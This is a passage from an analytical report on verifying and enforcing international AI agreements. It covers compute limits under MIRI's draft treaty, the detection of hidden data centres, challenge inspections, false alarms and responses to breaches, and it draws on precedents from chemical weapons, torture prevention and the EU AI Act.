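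*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would record all the traffic of a cluster. It covers whether the owner has declared everything truthfully, but not whether the declared work is allowed. As Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, owners could add taps to existing data centres, whereas a new security feature inside the chip usually has to wait for new chips.

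### Searching for undeclared sites

Everything so far concerns chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden chips the hardest of their three problems, and the figures they collected illustrate the difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify the facilities that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

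Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so the other 85 per cent of the chips should not be counted as missing. A government with access to sales records could find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that owners could be found for much of the remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips matched the ones in the calculation above, about a thousand of them, gathered in one place, could still break MIRI's limit in a month.

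Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Sites of that size need large cooling plants, while smaller ones look more like ordinary commercial buildings. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which software that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed the four smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study did not test sites that someone had deliberately disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state makes a serious effort to hide them.

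Whether this matters depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposals with bans starting at 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how long a hidden site running at 40 per cent utilisation would need to reach each level.

| Limit in FLOP | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 10^25 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
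| 10^26 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10^27 | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |

A site just too small for satellites to detect reliably would need around eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and its chips would be obsolete long before then. The same site would reach MIRI's limit in three days. A higher limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it also permits more capable models. Scher and colleagues chose the lower limit even though it is harder to verify, because they think models could become dangerous at a lower level of training compute than anyone expects.

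With a limit of 10^24, the search for smaller sites depends mainly on sales records, interviews with the technicians who build data centres, and whistleblowers. MIRI's draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, cancel secrecy contracts that prevent them from reporting a breach, and require the parties to offer them asylum. A secret project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. A smaller project needs fewer of them, so relying on witnesses also works less well as sites shrink.

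A party that suspected a particular building could request a challenge inspection, a procedure borrowed from the chemical weapons treaty. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. Inspectors would need good information about where to go, because one estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000.

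The draft also requires the Executive Council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The United States and China would be its only members at first, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to keep using their own satellites and spies, and the draft forbids them from interfering with each other's satellites and other remote sensing. But if American intelligence identified a suspicious warehouse in China, China could lawfully keep inspectors out. Making these inspections work against the two largest AI powers would require changing this rule, for example by denying the suspected country a vote, but either country might then refuse to join.

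### Whether compute stays a good proxy

Even a perfectly verified limit on training compute would fail if compute were the wrong thing to measure. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what models can do, but that tests of finished models are not yet good enough to replace compute as the measure. According to MIRI's summary, AI capabilities in 2026 were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

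The link between compute and capability is also weakening. Scher and colleagues estimate from past trends that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After three years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 27 times as much compute today. The Technical Body could lower the limit to compensate, and in an emergency its director could lower it immediately for 30 days. But offsetting three years of this trend would mean a limit of about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored, could reach that in a little over two months at 40 per cent utilisation. The Technical Body would then have to monitor even smaller clusters, which are the hardest to find.

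Scher and colleagues propose slowing the trend. Their draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, and would restrict larger permitted runs to a list of approved techniques. Monitoring runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would give the Technical Body some warning of progress that happened despite these rules. To verify the research ban, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

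This is a coherent answer, but it replaces a limit on hardware with a limit on research. A few people with ordinary computers can work on a better training method, and Scher and colleagues admit that such small efforts would be hard to detect. Progress can also be sudden. They cite an estimate that one invention, the *transformer* design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question of how much a research ban would slow the trend to future research. Until someone answers it, it would be unwise to assume that a compute limit can stay both meaningful and verifiable for decades.

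The limit also does little to control what people do with a finished model. Scher and colleagues concede that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. They therefore propose stopping training before anyone builds a model whose use would be catastrophic. Otherwise, they say, the agreement would also need controls on inference, which would be more intrusive. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is now dated. In July 2026, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing *automated* AI development. An agreement signed now would need a fresh assessment of whether it can leave inference largely unchecked.

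Enforcing a use ban requires investigating the use itself, even when training is controlled. Suppose inspectors confirm that a welfare ministry ran only an old, permitted model on registered chips, and that every segment they re-ran matched the log. The ministry may still have used the model to score claimants. Inspectors could check the model's inputs and outputs for this, but that would mean reading people's welfare files.

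## Deciding that a breach has occurred and responding to it

A complaint about a welfare office, or an odd power reading at a data centre, is only grounds for suspicion. The drafters of the agreement must settle who decides whether a party has broken it, how much proof they need, how fast they must decide, and what happens next.

| | Use ban, such as one on social scoring | Capability prohibition, such as a compute limit |
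|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A regulator or court independent of the accused | Technical staff establish the facts and a council of governments judges them |
| How much proof | Enough to convince a judge, who may hold secrecy against the accused | Suspicion for a short pause, much more for a penalty |
| How fast | Usually months or years | Hours or days |
| What follows | A finding, an order to stop, compensation, publicity, sometimes a fine | Closer monitoring, a shutdown, loss of chips, sanctions and, in one draft, force |

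### Who decides

A ministry accused of social scoring has no vote on the court's verdict, but a government accused of breaking an arms-control agreement often has a vote on whether it did, or an ally that has one. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report to a board of 35 governments, which decides whether a state has broken its obligations. Neither the IAEA nor its counterpart for chemical weapons, the OPCW, can impose heavy penalties. They leave those mainly to the UN Security Council and individual states (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*).

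Responding to a breach can take years, and it can fail. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021 over chemical weapons, but Russia, which supported Syria and has a veto in the Security Council, blocked stronger measures there. The United States and China also have vetoes, so an AI agreement that left penalties to the Council could not penalise either of them without its consent.

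Two-party agreements have the same difficulty. The New START treaty sent disputes over American and Russian nuclear weapons to a joint commission that decided by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Russia stopped attending the commission after October 2021 and halted inspections in August 2022. The United States then declared Russia in breach on its own authority and revoked Russian inspectors' visas.

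Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council decides whether a breach has occurred. Its first members are the United States and China, so each could block a finding against itself, as it could an inspection. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the proposal on the companion website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member council instead. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, other states elect the remaining ten, and a majority can find a violation or order a challenge inspection. Neither the United States nor China could block a decision alone, though either might ignore one.

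A technical body's report is useful even if governments block a formal verdict. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that IAEA findings may be more persuasive abroad than those of intelligence agencies, which hide their methods and serve one country. MIRI's draft has the Technical Body give the United States and China everything it collects, so each could at least judge the other's compliance for itself.

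### Why reciprocity fails for most use bans

When a court finds that a welfare office has been scoring claimants, it can order the office to stop. The office should also delete the scores and retake the decisions that relied on them, or people will go on losing benefits because of a system that is no longer running. Compensation covers losses that a fresh decision can't undo, such as an eviction. Publicity lets other claimants discover that the same software may have scored them. (Governments may want to keep findings about a compute limit partly secret, to protect intelligence sources or the methods that exposed the cheat.)

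These remedies do little against a company that never pays its fines or a government that ignores judgments. Other states then need their own response. The usual one in international relations is reciprocity, where each side keeps its promise because the other would otherwise stop keeping its own. For example, a country that raises its tariffs can expect higher tariffs on its exports.

Suppose a government secretly puts its whole population under AI surveillance. Its neighbour could threaten to do the same at home, but that would harm only the neighbour's own citizens. Treaty law addresses this problem in Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention, which lets states suspend a treaty in response to a serious breach, but not provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character. An agreement that both bans certain AI uses and limits compute should likewise make clear that a breach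 of the compute limit does not release any party from the use bans.

Some use bans protect people in other countries. Each side fears the other's autonomous weapons, so reciprocity could support a ban on them. Reciprocity could also deter one government from manipulating another's voters, although retaliating in kind would wrong voters who had no part in the breach. Other states can respond to domestic abuses by refusing to sell surveillance equipment, restricting trade or banning officials from travelling. These measures can hurt the offending state, but they also hurt the states that impose them, which have little to gain themselves.

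### Why reciprocity can work for a compute limit

A compute limit is more like a tariff agreement, because each side wants the other to hold back. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a race between two states or blocs that agree to stop and verify each other's compliance. Either could break the agreement suddenly, but the other can abandon it too as soon as it detects the breach, so a cheat struggles to build a large lead and has less reason to try.

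How well this works depends on how quickly the other side discovers the breach and which side was ahead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose both countries stop, one secretly resumes at its old pace, and the other resumes as soon as it finds out.

| Who cheats | Found out after two months | Found out after eight months |
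|---|---|---|
| China | United States leads by five months | China leads by one month |
| United States | United States leads by nine months | United States leads by 15 months |

These figures are only illustrative, because a secret project would probably be slower than an open one and the other side would need time to restart. But they show that a threat to resume training is weaker against the country in front. If American leaders thought a nine-month lead would be decisive, the prospect of China starting again would not deter them. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that a leader who expects a lasting advantage would have no incentive even to join a scheme for mutual warning.

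Reciprocity also requires that a return to the race be bearable. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built before anyone knows how to control it could plausibly lead to human extinction, and that even a 10 per cent chance of this is unacceptable. A government that agreed with them would endanger itself by carrying out a threat to resume the race. Their draft also leaves little room for such a threat, because a state that wants to withdraw must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. If a state cheats, the other parties are supposed to stop it rather than resume the race themselves.

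### From withholding chips to using force

The draft provides for increasingly severe responses.

| Response | When it applies |
|---|---|
| No sales of AI chips or chip-making equipment | The country has not joined |
| Chips switched off | The Technical Body can't get enough assurance that their use is permitted |
| More monitoring, surrender of AI hardware, a call for sanctions | The Executive Council finds a violation |
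| Trade and financial restrictions, visa bans, an appeal to the Security Council | There is credible evidence of prohibited work towards superintelligence |
| Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, military strikes | The same evidence, as a last resort or in an emergency |

The last row lists what the draft calls Protective Actions. A state that takes one must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and may not use it to seize territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out these terms strengthens deterrence and makes abuse less likely. They cite precedents such as Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

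The draft makes it harder to inspect a suspicious building than to attack it. A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, whereas any party may take Protective Actions on "credible evidence", which the article on Protective Actions does not define. The Council reviews the action, but the article does not require its prior approval. The legal basis is also weak. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but Article 51 refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and many international lawyers reject a right to strike before an attack is imminent.

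But milder penalties may not be enough. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. China or the United States could withstand economic pressure much better than North Korea could.

### Help or punishment

How harsh the response should be depends partly on why states break their promises. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, give three main reasons: treaties are ambiguous, governments lack the capacity to carry them out, and social or economic conditions change. If they are right, punishment usually doesn't address the cause. It is expensive, can start a cycle of retaliation, and works best against weak countries. Clearer rules, financial and technical help, and openness about what each party is doing should achieve more. These reasons don't explain every breach, though. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution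 was clearly worded and gave its parties enough time, and those with greater political capacity did not comply any better.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties, but deny that this shows penalties are unnecessary. States choose which treaties to make, and most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. We therefore learn little from compliance rates unless we also know a treaty's *depth*, meaning how much it changes what states do.

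They illustrate this with two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent and each threaten to abandon their agreement for a while if the other cheats. Deeper agreements need harsher punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. A threat lasting two periods is enough to protect a 5 per cent tariff cut, but even a threat to abandon the agreement forever protects a cut of only about 37 per cent.

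Chayes and Chayes's account fits many breaches of use bans. A city may honestly think its welfare rating system is a fraud check, and a ministry may not know that the city bought the system. Guidance and money for a competent regulator would help in both cases. The account of Downs and colleagues fits a strict compute limit, which would require the leading AI powers to give up something they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to get.

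There are exceptions on both sides. A ban on mass surveillance would demand a great deal of a government that depends on it to stay in power, and help with drafting regulations would not persuade that government to comply. A poor country that misses the deadline for registering its chips may simply need more inspectors. And if the limit were so high that nobody planned to exceed it, we could not infer from perfect compliance how states would treat a lower one.

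Both accounts give reasons to detect breaches early. Downs and colleagues say that a punishment must be at least as large as the cheat's gain. Suppose a breach is worth 100 and the chance of detection is 90 per cent. If the cheat keeps its gain even when caught, the penalty must exceed 111 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the other parties catch it in time to prevent any gain, a penalty of just over 11 is enough. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 200 in the first case and 100 in the second. Chayes and Chayes point out that a high chance of discovery deters cheating by reducing its expected benefits, whether or not sanctions follow.

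### False alarms

Early detection produces mistakes, especially when breaches are rare. Suppose 5,000 data centres are under observation and one of them is breaking the compute limit. A monitoring system flags 95 per cent of sites in breach, but also 1 per cent of innocent ones. One per cent of 4,999 is about 50, so inspectors should expect 50 false alarms and 0.95 of a true one:

chance that an alarm is right = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 49.99) ≈ 1.9 per cent

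About 98 in every 100 alarms would be false. If a tenth of the sites were in breach, the same system would produce 475 true alarms and 45 false ones, so 91 per cent of alarms would be correct. Regulators who act on complaints about use bans probably find breaches in a larger share of the cases they check than inspectors who screen every site, since people tend to complain where something has gone wrong.

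Inspectors can judge flagged sites more accurately by checking them again. The table is based on the assumption that each further check has the same error rates and errs independently of the others.

| Positive checks required | Innocent sites still flagged | Chance that the guilty site is still flagged | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 95 per cent | 1.9 per cent |
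| Two | 0.5 | 90 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Three | 0.005 | 86 per cent | 99 per cent |

Each extra check clears almost all the remaining innocent sites, but also gives the guilty site another chance to escape detection. The checks must also fail for different reasons, because an unusual but lawful workload that misleads one power meter will probably mislead a second. If half of the wrongly flagged sites failed again for this reason, 25 would remain, and an alarm would be right only 3.5 per cent of the time. An interview or a visit would be a better second check than another meter.

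*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes a similar trade-off in nuclear inspections, where some checks are cheap enough to use widely but often wrong, and others are reliable but costly. It makes sense to use the cheap checks first and save the costly ones for flagged sites. Fewer false alarms would also make governments more likely to take the remaining alarms seriously.

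Baker and colleagues propose a sequence of responses to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors could ask for an explanation, then sample more of the site's records or interview more of its staff, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, they could demand that the site switch off the chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also suggest imposing part of a penalty for an ambiguous breach, or the full penalty with some probability. Otherwise, a state could commit one large violation through many small acts, none of which anyone could prove.

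### Acting before the proof is complete

Courts can usually wait for better evidence in use-ban cases. The European Court of Human Rights normally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, although strong and consistent inferences can meet that standard. Nearly four years passed between Nikolay Glukhin's arrest on the Moscow metro and the judgment in his favour. The delay was unfair to him, but a late judgment can still end an unlawful practice and compensate its victims. Waiting is riskier under a capability prohibition, because once a prohibited training run has finished, a court has no reliable way to recall every copy of the model.

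MIRI's draft gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows for an explanation. A site with 10,000 chips could cross the draft's limit in about three days, so the Technical Body would have to use its power to switch off the chips before hearing the explanation.

Whether it should do so on weak evidence depends on what each mistake would cost. Acting is worthwhile on average if

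p > C ÷ (C + L)

where p is the chance that the site is in breach, C is the cost of acting against an innocent site, and L is the loss from leaving a guilty one alone. If L is 100 times C, the threshold is about 1 per cent, and a single alarm in the example justifies a pause. At $2 an hour per H100, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, switching off 10,000 chips for five days would cost $2.4 million. Fifty mistaken pauses of this size would cost $120 million. Governments would accept such a rule more readily if it compensated the owners of innocent sites.

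Using force requires far more evidence. If bombing a compliant data centre were as bad as missing one in breach, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Two positive checks would meet that threshold, yet more than a third of strikes made on that evidence would hit compliant sites. A strike on a nuclear-armed state could start a war, which would greatly raise C and therefore the threshold.

Inspectors would have more time to gather evidence if breaches took longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that verification and enforcement aim to make a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. A three-day run would then last most of a year, leaving time for a second and third check and perhaps a hearing.

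### How much doubt to accept

Engineers can estimate a monitoring system's error rate, but governments have to decide how many errors to tolerate. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this choice when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Other countries could detect atmospheric explosions from a distance, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors would therefore have visited the sites of some suspicious tremors, and the two governments argued over how many visits to allow.

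In August 1960, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspection visits a year after the United States suggested 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in spies. In a letter reproduced by the American Presidency Project, President Kennedy complained to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the Soviet Union had not matched an American reduction from 12–20 visits to 8–10. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven, and the Soviet Union was again offering two or three.

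Suppose that 70 unexplained tremors occurred in a year, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose at random which ones to visit. Three visits would give a 4 per cent chance of finding the test, and seven would give a 10 per cent chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, and a country that carried out several tests would run a higher risk of being caught. Still, no scientific finding could show that a 10 per cent chance of detection was acceptable and a 4 per cent chance was not.

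American opinion was divided too. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records disagreement within the Kennedy administration over how many inspections were necessary. Officials argued that with fewer than seven, the Soviet Union could hide underground tests of less than five kilotons, but The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that advances in seismology had made the demand look unwarranted. By April, the West was believed to have lowered its demand to an average of slightly more than four, according to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report in Papers Past.

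The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting of 15 July 1963 records that Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators he would allow no inspections. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which needed no inspections, and the three governments signed it on 5 August. Both superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

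Better monitoring might not settle a similar argument about AI. The War on the Rocks essay warns that each new monitoring measure can expose more secrets, while opponents at home can use any remaining doubt to demand further checks. It recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what will follow. Without agreement on inspections, they could copy the 1963 compromise and prohibit only training runs so large that satellites would probably reveal the data centre. Smaller runs would remain legal, as underground tests did.

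## Agreements and laws that already combine complaints with inspections

Governments have already built systems that gather evidence from victims and send inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one organisation inspects factories and investigates attacks. In torture prevention, one body hears complaints and another visits prisons. The European Union's AI Act has national regulators enforce most of its bans on AI uses and one central office supervise the most powerful models.

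### Chemical weapons: one organisation for possession and use

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and forbids its 193 parties to make, hold, transfer or use chemical weapons. It therefore combines a ban on use with something close to a capability prohibition, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with both.

The treaty defines chemical weapons by their purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine is legal for treating water but becomes a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a bomb. Because inspectors can't observe intentions, the treaty also lists, in three schedules, chemicals that have served as weapons or could help to make them. Companies that handle more than a set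 amount of a listed chemical must declare it, and many must accept inspections. The lists determine only what companies declare and inspectors visit, so an unlisted chemical is still a weapon if someone uses it as one.

An AI agreement could treat training compute in the same way. Developers would have to declare any training run above some threshold and allow checks on it, but the prohibition would depend on what the model can do or what its owner intends to use it for. The threshold could then be low without banning every harmless model above it.

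Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari warn in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the comparison between chemical weapons inspections and AI inspections has limits. Sarin, a nerve gas, has no civilian use, whereas AI chips have many, so AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. They are right about sarin, but the OPCW also deals with chlorine and ordinary industrial ingredients, so it has more practice with ambiguous materials than the sarin example suggests.

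The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves individual offenders to national police and courts. Each party must make the banned acts a crime for anyone on its territory and for its own citizens abroad. The Convention defines a weapon by purpose, which makes the ban very broad, so national courts have to decide its limits. In the United States, federal prosecutors used the law that carries out the Convention to charge Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist. She had spread toxic chemicals on the door handle, car and mailbox of a woman who was having an affair with Bond's husband, and the woman burned her thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned Bond's conviction, holding that Congress had not meant the law to cover a purely local crime.

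In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 routine inspections at industrial sites. Only 11 were at facilities handling the most dangerous chemicals, while 169 were at plants that make unlisted organic chemicals but could be adapted to make listed ones. About 5,000 sites were liable to inspection, so the average site could expect a visit about once every 20 years, though inspectors visited the riskiest sites much more often. Inspectors also oversaw the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical agents, which ended in July 2023 when the United States finished destroying its share.

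Most industrial plants get five days' notice of an inspection. A manager could hide some paperwork in that time but would find it hard to rebuild the pipes. A data centre operator, however, could stop a prohibited training run, copy the model and wipe the machines in an afternoon.

**Confidentiality.** Chemical companies accept inspections partly because the rules protect their secrets. Governments classify the information they hand over, and OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements and see only what their work requires. A special commission settles disputes over leaks, and the Director-General can lift the legal immunity of an employee responsible for a serious one. The instrument inspectors use to analyse samples can run in a "blinded" mode that displays only chemicals in the OPCW's own database, so ingredients the treaty doesn't cover stay secret. The device discussed earlier, which would report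 only how much training took place, is similar.

The Convention lets any party demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, on another party's territory. The host gets 12 hours' notice and can't refuse, but it can negotiate over what the inspectors see and may take up to 108 hours after they land to let them into the site. The 41 governments on the OPCW's Executive Council have 12 hours to stop a request they consider frivolous or abusive, which takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. Under MIRI's draft AI agreement, by contrast, a single objection blocks the visit.

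By 2025 no party had demanded a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors observe that states don't use the right when a great power backs the suspect. An accuser also takes a risk, because inspectors who find nothing will appear to clear the suspect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore let unusual computing activity trigger an AI inspection automatically, without one state accusing another. This would remove the political obstacle, but false alarms would send inspectors to innocent sites.

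Perhaps the unused right still deters some cheating, though nobody can measure that. It is better than having no inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, and Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme despite the treaty until defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a proposed verification method for the treaty out of concern for companies' proprietary information.

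### What happened in Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the suburbs of Damascus and under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Reports of chlorine attacks began in 2014, but nobody demanded a challenge inspection. The OPCW instead set up a fact-finding mission, which interviewed survivors and doctors, often outside Syria, and collected samples. The mission could determine whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but had no authority to identify the attacker.

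The UN Security Council gave that task to a joint UN and OPCW team in 2015. The team examined a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 and compared the chemical impurities in samples from the site with those in Syria's declared stockpile. The impurities matched, and the team held the Syrian government responsible. Routine work on declared weapons had thus supplied the evidence that identified who used an undeclared one. If separate organisations had kept the two sets of samples under rules that prevented sharing, the culprit might have been much harder to identify.

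Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate later that year. In June 2018 the Convention's parties voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers itself, and its new team attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force, including one in Douma that killed 43 people. The vote let the parties establish the facts despite the veto, but it gave them no way to enforce the findings. Suspending Syria's privileges in 2021 changed little.

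The impasse over Syria's declaration ended through events outside the treaty, when rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government admitted inspectors, and in 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites Assad's government had never declared might be connected with chemical weapons. Inspectors had rightly questioned gaps in the declaration for a decade, but they had not known where most of these sites were.

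Survivors took part only as witnesses, because the Convention lets states, but not individuals, raise a suspected breach. Some went to national courts instead. French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad in 2023 after victims filed a complaint. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because he had been a serving head of state when they issued it, and the judges then issued another. An AI agreement modelled only on the OPCW would leave a welfare claimant in the survivors' position, able to give evidence during an inspection but unable to trigger one.

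### Torture prevention: complaints and visits kept apart

In Koremenos and Raustiala's sample of treaties, few human rights agreements provided for inspections. Torture prevention is an exception, and its inspectors have wider access than those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Several bodies share the work of preventing torture.

| Body | Main source of information | Who sees the result |
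|---|---|---|
| UN Committee against Torture | State reports and individual complaints | The public |
| UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture | Visits | The government, and the public if the government agrees |
| National preventive mechanisms | Frequent visits in their own country | The government, with a public annual report |
| European Committee for the Prevention of Torture | Visits in Europe | The government, and the public if the government agrees |
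| European Court of Human Rights | Individual complaints | The public, in a binding judgment |

The Subcommittee and the national mechanisms come from the Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, which took effect in 2006. Members of these bodies may enter any place where people are held, including police cells, psychiatric wards and military prisons. They choose which places to visit and which detainees to interview, and no guard sits in on the interviews. A government can object to a visit only for urgent reasons, such as serious disorder in the prison, and only for as long as those reasons last. The European committee, part of the Council of Europe, has had similar rights since 1989.

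So a national-security clause need not keep inspectors out. The states that accepted these visits opened some of their most sensitive buildings to foreigners, though they could expect little in return. This weakens the claim that rights law can never provide for intrusive inspections, although states that torture systematically have less reason to join.

Governments accept this access because the inspectors report to them in confidence, and each government decides whether to publish its report. If a state stops cooperating, the Committee against Torture can publish the Subcommittee's report or make a public statement. The European committee can make such a statement by a two-thirds vote, and has done so about a dozen times in more than 500 visits. Most European governments eventually agree to publish, and some have agreed in advance to publish every report.

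Confidentiality suits visits that aim to improve a prison, but it would suit a use ban less well. A claimant whose benefits a scoring system has cut needs a finding she can show to a judge, and a report that only the ministry can read does not give her one. In Europe, a published visit report can support a complainant's case in court. Mohamed Dougoz, a Syrian man awaiting expulsion from Greece in the late 1990s, complained to the European Court of Human Rights about severe overcrowding in the places where the police held him. The European committee had not taken up his case, but it had criticised one of those places, the Athens police headquarters, after its own visits. In 2001 the court ruled in his favour without inspecting the cells, citing the committee's conclusions as support for his account.

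#### How often the visits happen

The Subcommittee normally visits fewer than ten countries a year, and the Protocol has more than 90 parties, so a country may wait a decade for a visit. The UN cash crisis has made this worse, leading to cancelled and postponed trips in 2025.

The national mechanisms depend on their own governments for money, which exposes them to pressure at home but protects them from funding shortages in Geneva. They also visit far more often than foreign inspectors do. France's inspectorate alone visits more than 100 places of detention in a typical year. Foreign inspectors who come once in ten years can't provide regular monitoring, so their visits are more useful for checking whether the national inspectors are independent and competent.

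Inspectors with a right of access can be refused entry even in a country with reliable courts. In October 2022 the Subcommittee suspended its visit to Australia because the states of New South Wales and Queensland had refused to let it into some facilities. It cancelled the rest of the visit in February 2023. Australia's national government had accepted the Protocol, but the states ran most of the prisons. The same could happen with AI inspections, since cities and regions run many welfare and police systems.

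Richard Carver and Lisa Handley compared 16 countries over 30 years in *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016). Practices at the moment of detention, such as promptly telling a prisoner's family and giving the prisoner access to a lawyer, were most strongly linked to a decline in torture. Prosecuting torturers and visiting prisons were also associated with less torture, but complaints bodies had no measurable effect. As with state reports, countries that admit visitors may already be improving. Complaints bodies may have done badly because prisoners fear the guards they complain about. A benefit claimant takes less risk by complaining, but an engineer who reports a secret training run is closer to the prisoner's position.

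### The EU AI Act: one law, two kinds of supervisor

The AI Act is the closest existing template for an agreement that covers both uses and capabilities. Marcelin describes its enforcement as a hybrid of central and national supervision. *General-purpose models* are models that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 3.

| | Banned practices (Article 5) | General-purpose models (Articles 53 to 55) |
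|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Mostly national authorities; the AI Office for some systems; the European Data Protection Supervisor for EU institutions | The AI Office |
| Who has a right to complain | Anyone | Companies that build AI systems on such models |
| Main powers | Demanding documents, inspecting premises, testing products, ordering them off the market | Demanding information, evaluating models, ordering changes, restricting or withdrawing a model |
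| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.4 billion for a banned practice and €600 million for failing to control a dangerous model. The AI Office can also enter premises and interview people when it investigates a finished system under its own authority. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* does not include such visits in its list of powers over models. EU inspectors therefore have a clearer right to enter a company to investigate what its product does to people than to investigate how it trained the underlying model.

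Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with *systemic risk* to test them, reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. MIRI would ban a training run a tenth that size. The EU uses compute to decide whom to watch, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention uses its lists of chemicals, and the Act makes no ability illegal in itself. The Act's record can therefore show how a regulator supervises powerful models, but it offers little evidence of how a regulator would stop someone from making one.

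#### Who can complain about a model

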